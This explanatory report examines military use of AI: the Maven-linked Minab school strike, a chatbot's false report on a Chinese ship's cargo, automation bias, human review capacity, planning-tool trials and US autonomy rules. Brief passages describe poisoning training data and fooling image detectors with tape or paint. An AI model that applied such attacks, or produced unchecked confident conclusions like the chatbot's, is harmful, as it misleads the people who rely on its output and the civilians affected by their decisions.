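Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge, offered a different explanation early on. He told Military Times that the main problem was that the military site was less than 100 yards from the school. Later accounts indicate that the record was wrong about the school building itself. If so, a more precise weapon would not have helped.

### Would it have happened without AI?

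The evidence points most strongly to outdated data. CNN reported in March that Central Command had used outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Bloomberg's sources described the same problem in more detail six months later. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained the outdated data that went into Maven.

US planners had made a similar mistake long before Maven. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The planners meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong, and the databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at its old address.

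There is no public evidence that a model misread anything in Minab. Military Times cites Defense Department data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time, a poor record for finding camouflaged tanks in a field. But the school was a fixed building with a known location, and the database already listed its use incorrectly.

Speed may have made the old mistake more dangerous. Suppose one target record in 500 is badly out of date. A force that strikes 50 targets a day would hit a wrong one about every ten days, and could stop to review its records after the first. A force that strikes 1,000 a day would hit about two on the first day, before anyone had learned of the problem.

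The investigators also reportedly found that some Central Command personnel wrongly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, so they took the absence of a warning as a good sign. Skitka's students made the same omission error when their aid failed to prompt them.

If ten of 1,000 target records are out of date and the software flags nine of them, one unflagged target is wrong. If the software doesn't check for outdated records, all ten go unflagged. An officer who sees no warning is looking at the same screen in both cases, but the target is about ten times more likely to be wrong without the check.

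According to Hindustan Times, Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was to blame. That may describe the product accurately. It would also mean that some staff were relying on the software to catch faults when its maker considered that someone else's job. There is no public information on whether Palantir or the military had led them to expect this of the software.

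Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. They also pointed to cuts in the staff who work on protecting civilians. Even a planner who suspected that a record was old might have had no time to check it and no specialist to ask.

### The inquiry and the new software

The Pentagon said in March that it was investigating, and members of Congress wrote to ask whether Maven had picked out the school. Some Pentagon personnel had reportedly known within hours that the United States was responsible. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), so Bloomberg's account depends on officials who described an unpublished investigation.

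David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since that is how the military describes its procedure, but the software may still have influenced that decision. Humans also made the final decisions in the Vincennes disaster and the shooting down of the Tornado. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

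The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that the United States denies the claims. The mission's report is not legally binding. Its finding concerns American responsibility for the attack, so it doesn't establish how much of the fault lay with the software.

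After the strike became known, Palantir built new tools for Maven. A source told Bloomberg that the tools recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Staff had wrongly assumed that Maven already did this kind of checking.

How well these tools work is unknown. A tool that compares new images with an old record might flag a playground inside a supposed barracks. But a tool that reads only the main database would miss a warning stored in a separate system, as the 2019 warning was. Staff also now have more reason to be reassured when no flag appears, which could make another omission error more likely if the tools miss something. Maven could reduce that risk by showing which checks it has run on each target and the date of the newest image it used.

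### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the third case for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Many other outlets covered it, but they relied on CNN's story, so they don't independently confirm it. Neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions.

The episode began with intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo list. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepted signals and wrongly reported that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

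The analyst did not notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated across the US military. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four of CNN's sources said the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air.

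Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot confused similar materials or invented the connection. CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may not matter much, because a former senior official said the government's tools were mostly copies of commercial ones.

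Such cargoes are so rare that most alarms about them would probably be false, as with the missile launchers, so the claim deserved more suspicion than an ordinary one. The analyst may have had a reason to ask about this particular ship, which would make the claim more likely to be true, but the chatbot's answer alone was still a weak basis for boarding it.

### How a familiar format hid the source

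Commanders trusted the report partly because it looked like all the others. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in that format. They had some reason to, because someone who wrote such a report by hand had to read the sources and put the conclusion into words, and would have had several chances to notice that the manifest did not support it. A chatbot can produce the same layout and tone without that work.

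The format may also have made the error harder to find. The manifest and the intercepted signals were real, so a reader who only confirmed that they existed would have found nothing wrong. The mistake was in the conclusion drawn from them, and a reader could detect it only by going back to the sources and checking what the cargo was.

The report gave a machine's guess the authority of a human analyst, so the people who received it had no reason to apply any doubts they had about chatbots. The reverse had happened on the Vincennes, where the "F-14" label gave a human guess the authority of a machine.

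False AI outputs similar to the one in the report have appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, according to one source cited in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Some officials told CNN that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports faster. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several also thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, and officials said there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

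The late check worked, although nobody has publicly explained what prompted it. Ships move slowly and boarding a Chinese one is obviously risky, so officials had time and a strong reason to check again. The planners of the first day's strikes on Iran had much less time for each target.

Officers should still consider reports that involved AI. A chatbot that searches thousands of manifests could find a real shipment that no analyst had time to look for, and a commander who dismissed the finding because it came from a chatbot would let the weapons components through. The commander needs to know that the conclusion came from a chatbot and whether anyone has checked it against the manifest.

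### Which remedy would have helped?

The table shows where each failure appears to lie. Except for the outline of events, nearly every entry depends on unnamed sources.

| | Gaza | Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Some training labels may have been wrong | An old record listed the school as a military site | No known fault |
| Model | About 10% of the people it marked were errors | No known fault | It misidentified the cargo |
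| Reviewers | They checked little beyond the target's sex | They expected Maven to flag old intelligence | The analyst missed the error, and officials caught it late |
| Orders | Commanders approved the lists despite the known errors | A demand for speed left less time for checks | No common standard for checking AI output |

A more accurate model would have helped most in the case of the ship. In Gaza it would have marked fewer people by mistake, but commanders could then have lowered the cutoff and lengthened the list until the error rate was back at 10%. The remedy in Gaza is stricter rules for strikes, such as requiring independent evidence on each person and allowing fewer bystander deaths. In Minab, a better model using only the same database might have recommended the same building.

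Fresh data would have prevented the Minab strike if it had reached the planners. Getting it to them requires connecting the systems where analysts record changes to the one that supplies targets, and having someone check recent images of any site with an old record. Fresh data would not have helped with the ship because, as far as anyone has reported, the manifest was accurate and the chatbot drew the wrong conclusion from it.

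The best remedy for an unchecked inference is to have a second analyst read the original sources before seeing the chatbot's answer. A label saying that AI produced the conclusion would also have given commanders a reason to ask for that check. It would have helped little in the other two cases, because the Israeli officers knew the names came from Lavender and the American planners knew they were using Maven.

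Determining how much the software contributed in Minab requires the records of what it displayed. The Pentagon used such records in its published investigation of the Vincennes disaster. A comparable account of Minab would give the date of the newest image attached to the school's record, what Maven showed when it recommended the site, and what the officer who approved the strike looked at beforehand.

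## Should commanders limit their dependence on learned systems?

Commanders have good reason to limit their dependence on learned systems, but the case is much stronger for missile strikes, which can't be undone, than for draft orders, which staff can correct before anyone acts on them. Officers who wrote about the question in 2026 generally welcomed AI in headquarters but wanted people to keep making certain decisions. They disagreed about which ones, and trials of AI planning tools have not settled the matter.

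### Wars the software has not seen

Combat data are scarce, and the next war may be very different from the last one. CSET points out that commanders struggle to get accurate data even about their own forces. It also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as where a shell will land, from predictions about what an enemy will choose to do, which remain uncertain no matter how much data there is.

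Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, reported in an April 2026 paper that Maven's image-recognition software was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion because it had trained on pictures from the American war in Afghanistan. Adding satellite images of Ukraine to the training data fixed the problem. The United States had time to do this because it was not fighting in the war. A country under attack might have to use the old version for weeks.

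A related problem with planning software is that someone has to decide what counts as a good plan. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, examines COA-GPT, an experimental US Army program that drafts battle plans and scores them in simulation. A plan earns 10 points each time it destroys an enemy unit or takes key terrain, and loses 10 each time a friendly unit is lost or retreats. Suppose one plan captures a bridge by going around the enemy, with no losses on either side, and scores 10. Another captures the same bridge by fighting through the enemy, destroys four enemy units, loses two and scores 30. A staff that always chose the higher score would lose two units to take a bridge it could have taken without losses. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, compares this scoring to the body counts of the Vietnam War, which units inflated to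 please their superiors.

But human planners also learn from past wars. The events Gallitelli cites as defying prediction, the German offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's resistance in 2022, surprised people. Learned systems are also not always the worst at coping with change. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* compared AI with conventional optimisation software for mission planning and found that AI typically did worse but could be more robust when the environment changed. People have one advantage, since an officer can say that a situation looks strange, while a network may give a wrong answer with high confidence, as the Air Force's target recogniser did.

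### An enemy who wants the software to fail

Accuracy figures from tests may not hold in combat, where the enemy can influence which cases come up. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes two ways an enemy can cause errors. It can poison the training data, so that a system learns to mistake civilian vehicles for military ones, or it can alter objects in the field. Researchers have made image software read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign by sticking a few pieces of tape on the stop sign.

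An enemy trick that fools a detector may barely lower its overall accuracy. Suppose a detector labels 98% of vehicles correctly in an area with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. If the enemy finds a paint pattern that hides every launcher, the detector will miss all 100 but still label about 97% of the vehicles correctly.

Armies have long fooled human observers too, with decoys and camouflage. But the tape would not fool a driver, and a dummy tank that fools an observer may not fool a heat sensor. The threat is therefore a better reason to combine people and software with different weaknesses than to give up either. Poisoned data are harder to deal with, because the system behaves exactly as it did in testing. Protection has to come earlier, from checks on where the data came from, and Americans for Responsible Innovation considers it unclear how good those checks are.

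### One model in every headquarters

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone consults the same model and nobody is left to notice what it misses.

The main danger of relying on a shared model is that every headquarters could make the same mistake at once, even if the average number of mistakes doesn't rise. Suppose each of ten headquarters has a one-in-ten chance of falling for an enemy feint. If their mistakes are independent, one will fall for it on average, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If all ten follow a single model that is wrong equally often, the average is still one, but the chance that all ten fall for it and the whole force moves the wrong way is one in ten.

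Real staffs are less independent than this, because their officers went to the same schools and read the same doctrine. A shared model also has the advantage that one update can correct the fault everywhere once someone finds it. That helps if the fault appears in an exercise, but not if it first appears on the day of the feint.

### Is there time to check?

Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may produce results faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The harm from rushing depends on which errors a careful reviewer would have caught.

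Suppose software suggests 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer catches half of the wrong ones but also rejects 10% of the good ones, perhaps because the evidence looks weak. This reviewer approves 860 targets, of which 50, or 5.8%, are wrong. A hurried reviewer catches only 10% of the wrong ones and rejects 2% of the good ones, and approves 972 targets, of which 90, or 9.3%, are wrong. Without review the error rate would be 10%, so the hurried reviewer lowers it very little.

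Careful review prevents 40 wrong approvals here but loses 72 good targets. A commander should accept that trade if the wrong targets are family homes and the good ones are supply trucks, but the answer is less obvious if the good ones are launchers about to fire on a city. The answer also depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. The table compares careful and hurried review of 1,000 suggestions, with the reviewers' habits unchanged.

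| Suggestions that are wrong | Wrong approvals prevented | Extra good targets lost | Good targets lost per mistake prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 79 | 20 |
| 10% | 40 | 72 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 160 | 48 | 0.3 |

A commander who knew that the software had moved from the top row to the bottom one would have every reason to slow down.

Reviewing 1,000 strikes for 20 minutes each takes 333 hours. That is a day's work for 14 people working around the clock, or for about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, gives a figure of roughly 86 seconds per decision for 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, but this applies only if one person takes every decision in turn. The shortage of time is therefore partly a shortage of trained staff, which a commander can foresee before a war starts, although one officer may still have to give final approval for every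 strike.

These sums treat all mistakes alike, though a wrong target may be an empty shed or a school. They also leave out that some targets will move during a 20-minute review, and that some rejected ones will come back later with better evidence. Reviewers get tired, and they check less when the software has been right all day. The sums count only the targets the software suggested, not those it missed. A reviewer who sees only the software's own evidence may catch far fewer than half of its errors, however long the review takes.

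The War on the Rocks essay proposes using AI to improve the review, as a "live red team" that continually tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This could save time, but a red team built on the same model might share its blind spots. The essay acknowledges that software may determine which options a commander sees, and that questioning its reasoning can use up the time it saved.

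### Losing the skill to work without it

People who stop doing a task tend to get worse at it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that a commander's intuition comes from practice and weakens without it. Dobos and colleagues discuss what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling, in which soldiers who let software handle hard moral choices may be unable to make them when the software is unavailable.

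Software can be unavailable for many reasons. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie used AI on a brigade staff during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where they had a reliable connection and no enemy jamming it. Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, they advise staffs to assume that the connection will fail and to rehearse planning without the tools. The supplier's safeguards can also block a model's output. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on analysing ten invented crises for a commander. The content filter on one model, Claude Fable 5.1, cut off every brief on one crisis and four of the five on another, mid-sentence and without a refusal message.

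The usual argument against limits is that AI frees officers from drudgery so that they can practise harder things. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Thad Weist and Skyler Kepley, Small Wars Journal, 2026) argues this after a trial at the US Army's staff college. That may be right, but the paper does not report testing what the students could do without the AI afterwards. Some skills are safe to lose, such as steering an F/A-18 off a catapult by hand, because the computer that does it is reliable and always on board, but a planning tool that needs a network connection is neither reliable nor always available.

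Experience at the Marine Corps' staff college suggests that the loss would hurt most when officers work outside their own specialty. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports that student officers were more likely to use a language model in those cases. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener to consult it when playing a logistics planner. Within their own fields, officers often found its answers redundant. This is a sensible way to fill a gap, but it means that people rely on the model most where they are least able to spot its mistakes. The next generation of specialists will also have to develop expertise, and much of that learning comes from routine work that beginners can now hand over to the model.

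### Who answers for the decision?

When software nominates the wrong target and nobody understands why, it is hard to say who was at fault. The War on the Rocks essay describes how, after a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, which is how a force learns from its errors. Such a reconstruction is impossible if no one can trace how a system reached its recommendation. Dobos and colleagues also warn that people who can share the blame with a machine may take less care.

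But a commander cannot see inside an intelligence analyst's head either, and is still responsible for acting on the analyst's report. A commander can reasonably know how reliable a source has been, what evidence supports its claim and who has checked it. Software can leave a better record than people do, as when the data tapes of the USS Vincennes contradicted its crew's memories. So the argument justifies requiring complete logs, including the model version and the data it used, more than it justifies a ban. Commanders still couldn't tell from a log why a network ranked one house above another.

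### What limits cost

People make terrible mistakes without AI. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

Ramos thinks that software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But Ramos would let it inform the decision, not make it, at least in close combat on the ground, where soldiers have to judge whether a child by the road is playing or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons might be acceptable at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. The story supports using software to inform decisions better than it supports leaving those decisions to humans,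 because a human with experienced men and plenty of information made the wrong call. The sky can be confusing too, as the Patriot crews found in 2003 when it was full of friendly aircraft.

Refusing good advice can also get people killed. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads US Air Force Special Operations Command, credits a machine-learning tool with saving many aircraft in the war with Iran (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). Nobody flew the same missions without the tool, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But if Conley is right, a commander who had delayed it for another year of testing would have lost some of those aircraft.

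Another concern is losing to a faster enemy. Gallitelli notes that a human staff usually has time to compare two or three plans, while COA-GPT can produce dozens within seconds. The three captains warn that their brigade's advantage would disappear if Russian or Chinese staffs adopted AI faster or used it better, though they expect disciplined use to matter more than fast adoption. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Untying the Ooda Loop* argues that armies in a hurry are losing the feedback that lets them correct themselves. In the "OODA loop", devised by the American strategist John Boyd, commanders observe, orient, decide, act and then start again with what they have learned. The article argues that these armies are reducing the loop to predicting and acting.

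Speed matters far more for some decisions than for others. A crew under missile attack may have only seconds to decide, while an attacker targeting a building that has stood for ten years usually loses little by looking at a new photograph first.

### Trials of AI planners against human staffs

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software teams had about two weeks to build planning tools. The table compares their results with those of the Army staff college.

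| Trial | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Decisions about seven times faster with AI | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH-2 | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Accounts differ |
| DASH-3 | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48% of people's |
| Army staff college | Two students with AI took 2 hours, 14 without it took about 5 | The AI brief was 60% equivalent to the human one |

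Some of the AI's plans in DASH-2 would not have worked, according to Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather. In an Air Force account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true, since people's plans also fail. Henley adds that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Another tool's recommendations were 70% valid, and one adjustment would have raised that above 90%. If only 70% of 300 options were valid, staff would still have to find the 90 bad ones.

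The DASH-3 figures in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* need careful reading, though they appear to show AI tools far outperforming human planners. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, explains why in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which the people often forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

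The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Drafting plans is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme. If software did all 13 steps and got each one right 97% of the time, with independent errors, about a third of its plans would contain at least one error.

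Still, war also puts tired people under stress with unfamiliar problems, so the conditions that put people at a disadvantage in the test were realistic. It would be more useful to know how well people do with the tool. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, predicts in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that teams of people and machines will outperform either alone. The headline figures from DASH-3 compare software with people, so they cannot confirm her prediction. The Air Force continued the series in 2026 with a broader experiment, which Edwards (2026) describes in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*.

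AI did less well at the Army staff college at mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what problem it faces. Its text was often clearer than the human staff's, but it could not draw maps. When slides that depended on visuals were excluded, its equivalence to the human product rose from 60% to 90%. The AI also left out elements such as risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley blame on gaps in their instructions. They scored the AI by its resemblance to the human product, so it could lose points for differing from the staff's work but could get no credit for improving on it.

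Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested the same step with newer models, against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts. The best model met 62% of them. Across all the models, the pass rate was 58% for facts stated in a single document and 33% for judgements that the model had to infer. About 60% of the failures were omissions, which a reader can easily miss because there is no wrong sentence to notice. Every model was weaker on inferred judgements, so a force that bought from several companies would get less variety than it might expect. But the benchmark includes no briefs by human staffs, so it can't show whether people would do better.

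The labour that AI saves also tempts commanders to cut staff. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* argues that AI could make headquarters smaller and harder for an enemy to detect, but warns that removing too many experts leaves single points of failure. It proposes trying the idea in one pilot headquarters first. The staff college trial replaced 14 people with two. Making that cut permanent would leave 12 fewer people to check the software's work, when careful review of 1,000 targets a day takes about 42 people.

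### Where to set the limit

Limits do not have to apply across the board. The main proposals differ in what triggers them.

| Limit by | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task | AI may draft orders but not choose the plan | Errors in drafts still shape the choice |
| Tempo | A person gets at least 5 seconds before an autonomous attack | Five seconds is too short for a real check |
| Reversibility | Software may move a camera but not fire | Autonomy is most useful where nobody can intervene |
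| Evidence | A unit may use a system only in conditions where it has passed tests | Nobody can test for every place and enemy |

The three captains favour limiting AI by task. Their brigade used it to pull tasks and deadlines out of orders, and to turn an officer's 20-minute spoken explanation of a plan into a formatted draft within half an hour. People devised the plan itself, and the captains would also have only people authorise fire and accept risk. This division is clear and easy to teach. But the clerical work contained errors, including invented names and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes, and a commander who plans with wrong travel times may choose the wrong plan. In DASH-3, the best software beat people at drafting plans, which also casts doubt on where the captains draw the line. They never tried AI on that task, so their exercise can't show that people would have done it better.

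The easiest limit to write into law is a minimum time for human decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require five seconds before an autonomous attack, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. It cites research, including a study of drivers in automated cars, suggesting that people grasp little of a situation in under three seconds and that their understanding improves until about seven. The group calls five seconds a bare minimum and says in its paper that ten were too few for the Patriot crews to exercise real control. More time doesn't guarantee a check either, as the reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets show.

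Whether an action can be reversed is a better guide to how much commanders should rely on software. The false report about the Chinese ship did little damage because the military could still call off the boarding. By this standard, software could freely suggest where to look next, but a strike would need independent evidence. However, autonomy is most valuable when the enemy has cut the radio link, which is also when nobody can recall the weapon. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that operating without a link is both the strongest military argument for autonomy and the situation with the highest risk.

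CSET recommends that commanders authorise a system for a particular time, place and context, and that units recertify regularly. Operators involved in lethal decisions should also have to pass an examination. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes adding a document for each system that lists its known failures and unsuitable uses. These limits can be loosened as well as tightened, which answers much of the objection that caution leads to deaths. Commanders can trust a system more if it keeps passing tests in the conditions at hand, and a sceptical commander then has less excuse for ignoring it.

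Limits work best when they depend on both the evidence that a system is reliable and whether its actions can be undone, with stricter proof for those that can't. The hard part is keeping the evidence current once a war has started. A headquarters could pick 50 of the day's suggestions at random and have people check them using the original sources, without seeing the software's reasoning. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 17 hours, or a day's work for two people. If the share of wrong suggestions rose from 10% to 40%, the checkers would find about 20 errors instead of five, and the commander could slow down that evening. But if only one record in 500 were badly out of date, a sample of 50 would include one on only about one day in ten.

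## What do military rules and doctrine require?

The strictest American rules apply to weapons that can select their own targets. The Pentagon has to test such a weapon in realistic conditions and train its operators before it enters service. Far fewer binding rules apply to people who use advisory software such as Maven. The plainest references to automation bias are in international texts that no state has to obey.

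### The law of war

The law of war places the same duties on an officer who approves a target suggested by software such as Maven as on one who found the target with binoculars. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

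The protocol does not mention automation bias but could still cover it. An officer who had ten minutes and a current photograph, but approved the software's label without looking at the photograph, has probably not done everything feasible. An officer who had only 20 seconds is harder to judge, because what is feasible depends on time and staff. A headquarters that plans 1,000 strikes for one day therefore reduces how much its reviewers can feasibly check. One answer is that the planners share the duty and could have chosen fewer targets or assigned more reviewers. But lawyers usually argue this after the harm is done, using records that the military controls.

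### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds every part of the department that designs, buys, tests or uses autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected.

Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that it was vague on purpose, because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. The vagueness is reasonable, since a crew under missile attack has much less time to deliberate than a planner with a week. It also makes the standard hard to enforce, because a commander could call even a 20-second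 review appropriate.

The testing rules require weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A realistic test of a person detector would therefore have to include people trying to evade it, as the Marines did with their cardboard box. Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests.

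These tests have to give "sufficient confidence", but the directive does not attach a number to it. Suppose the Pentagon wanted to be 95% confident that a weapon attacks the wrong object in fewer than 1% of engagements. Even a weapon that made no mistakes would need 299 independent trials, because one with a true error rate of 1% would have a 5% chance of getting through that many without an error:

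0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

Showing an error rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials. Few programmes could afford that many live tests, and the result would hold only for the conditions tested.

After a software update, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work, using simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. This makes frequent updates practical, but a learned system may depend on faults in the simulator where it trained, and retesting it there would not reveal them.

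The services must certify that operators have had training in what a system can do, and must review that training so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits. This is the closest the directive comes to a rule against automation bias. It never uses that term, and its only mention of bias concerns unintended bias in the software. Because the directive lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure, a test team would have good reason to measure how often operators follow wrong advice, but it is not required to.

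The Pentagon also guarded against too much caution. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing mistaken attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, rather than avoiding all risk by never firing.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Retraining a neural network could change its behaviour substantially, but the directive gives no test for what counts as substantial.

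Some defensive systems are exempt from the senior review, including supervised ones that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden or massed attacks. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit this description, although Patriot was involved in two of the best-documented mistakes with automated weapons. The exemption is practical because people may be too slow to stop a missile attack, and the testing and training rules still apply. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review for other weapons when the need is urgent, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

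Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a policy, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Over-reliance on advice is mostly a problem with software that the directive doesn't cover.

### Where advisory software falls

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one whose software points out possible targets to an operator. It can therefore cover this function in one system and not in another. The directive applies if software on an armed drone draws a box around a vehicle for the drone's operator, but apparently not if Maven draws the same box on a screen at headquarters, even when someone fires a missile at the vehicle a few minutes later.

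CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. Planning tools in the chain would skip the senior review designed for autonomous weapons as long as a person still selected the targets, because the chain would then count as semi-autonomous. The Pentagon would only have to test the chain against an adapting enemy and certify the training of its users. Retesting could delay useful updates, however, and Maven also handles logistics and budgets, which don't need such rules. The Pentagon could limit the change to the functions that find, rank or nominate targets.

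Such a change might have helped a little at Minab. Some Central Command staff wrongly expected Maven to flag old intelligence, and training in the software's limits could have corrected that expectation. The change would have done less about the outdated record. The directive's only explicit requirement to monitor changes in a system's data is part of the senior review, which semi-autonomous systems do not go through.

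The directive's main aim is to prevent "unintended engagements", attacks on people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. The Minab strike does not clearly fit that definition, because the planners intended to hit the building but believed it was a military site. Rules that make weapons do what commanders intend cannot prevent attacks based on wrong information.

### The revision due in September 2026

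The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress. On 5 June 2026 the White House sent *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to the heads of the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several other departments. CSIS reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, the first time the policy has had a fixed schedule.

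The deadline was in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

Just Security gives an example of what a new version of the directive could settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation as a target, but not tanks in general. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is unclear whether the operator or the software selected those targets. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack is responsible if a drone hits an unlawful target.

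According to the same article, it is unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan a task and carry out several steps of it on their own. A yearly review would help the Pentagon keep up with such software, but it would also give officials a regular chance to loosen the rules.

### Targeting doctrine

Doctrine describes how a force should normally operate, but lets commanders judge when to depart from it. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how the US services choose targets together. It is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it, and the only edition available to the public dates from 2018. Most of what outsiders know about the new text comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters reviewed it. NDTV carried their story as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

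According to that story, the doctrine states that a human initiates actions in today's systems. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

This would change what happens when a person fails to act. A distracted officer delays a strike that a human has to start, but lets it go ahead if the software starts it and the human only monitors. Patriot's two modes differed in the same way. When the software starts strikes, an omission error could kill people rather than cause a delay, although in a missile attack the delay could kill people too.

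A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This doesn't contradict the new chapter, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future.

The doctrine also warns forces not to depend too heavily on AI output without human control, according to *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same story on Mail.ru. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but NDTV reports that it does not supply any. Such a warning is useful mainly if staff also have a procedure to follow, such as viewing the original imagery before the software's label. The public cannot see whether the doctrine contains such a procedure.

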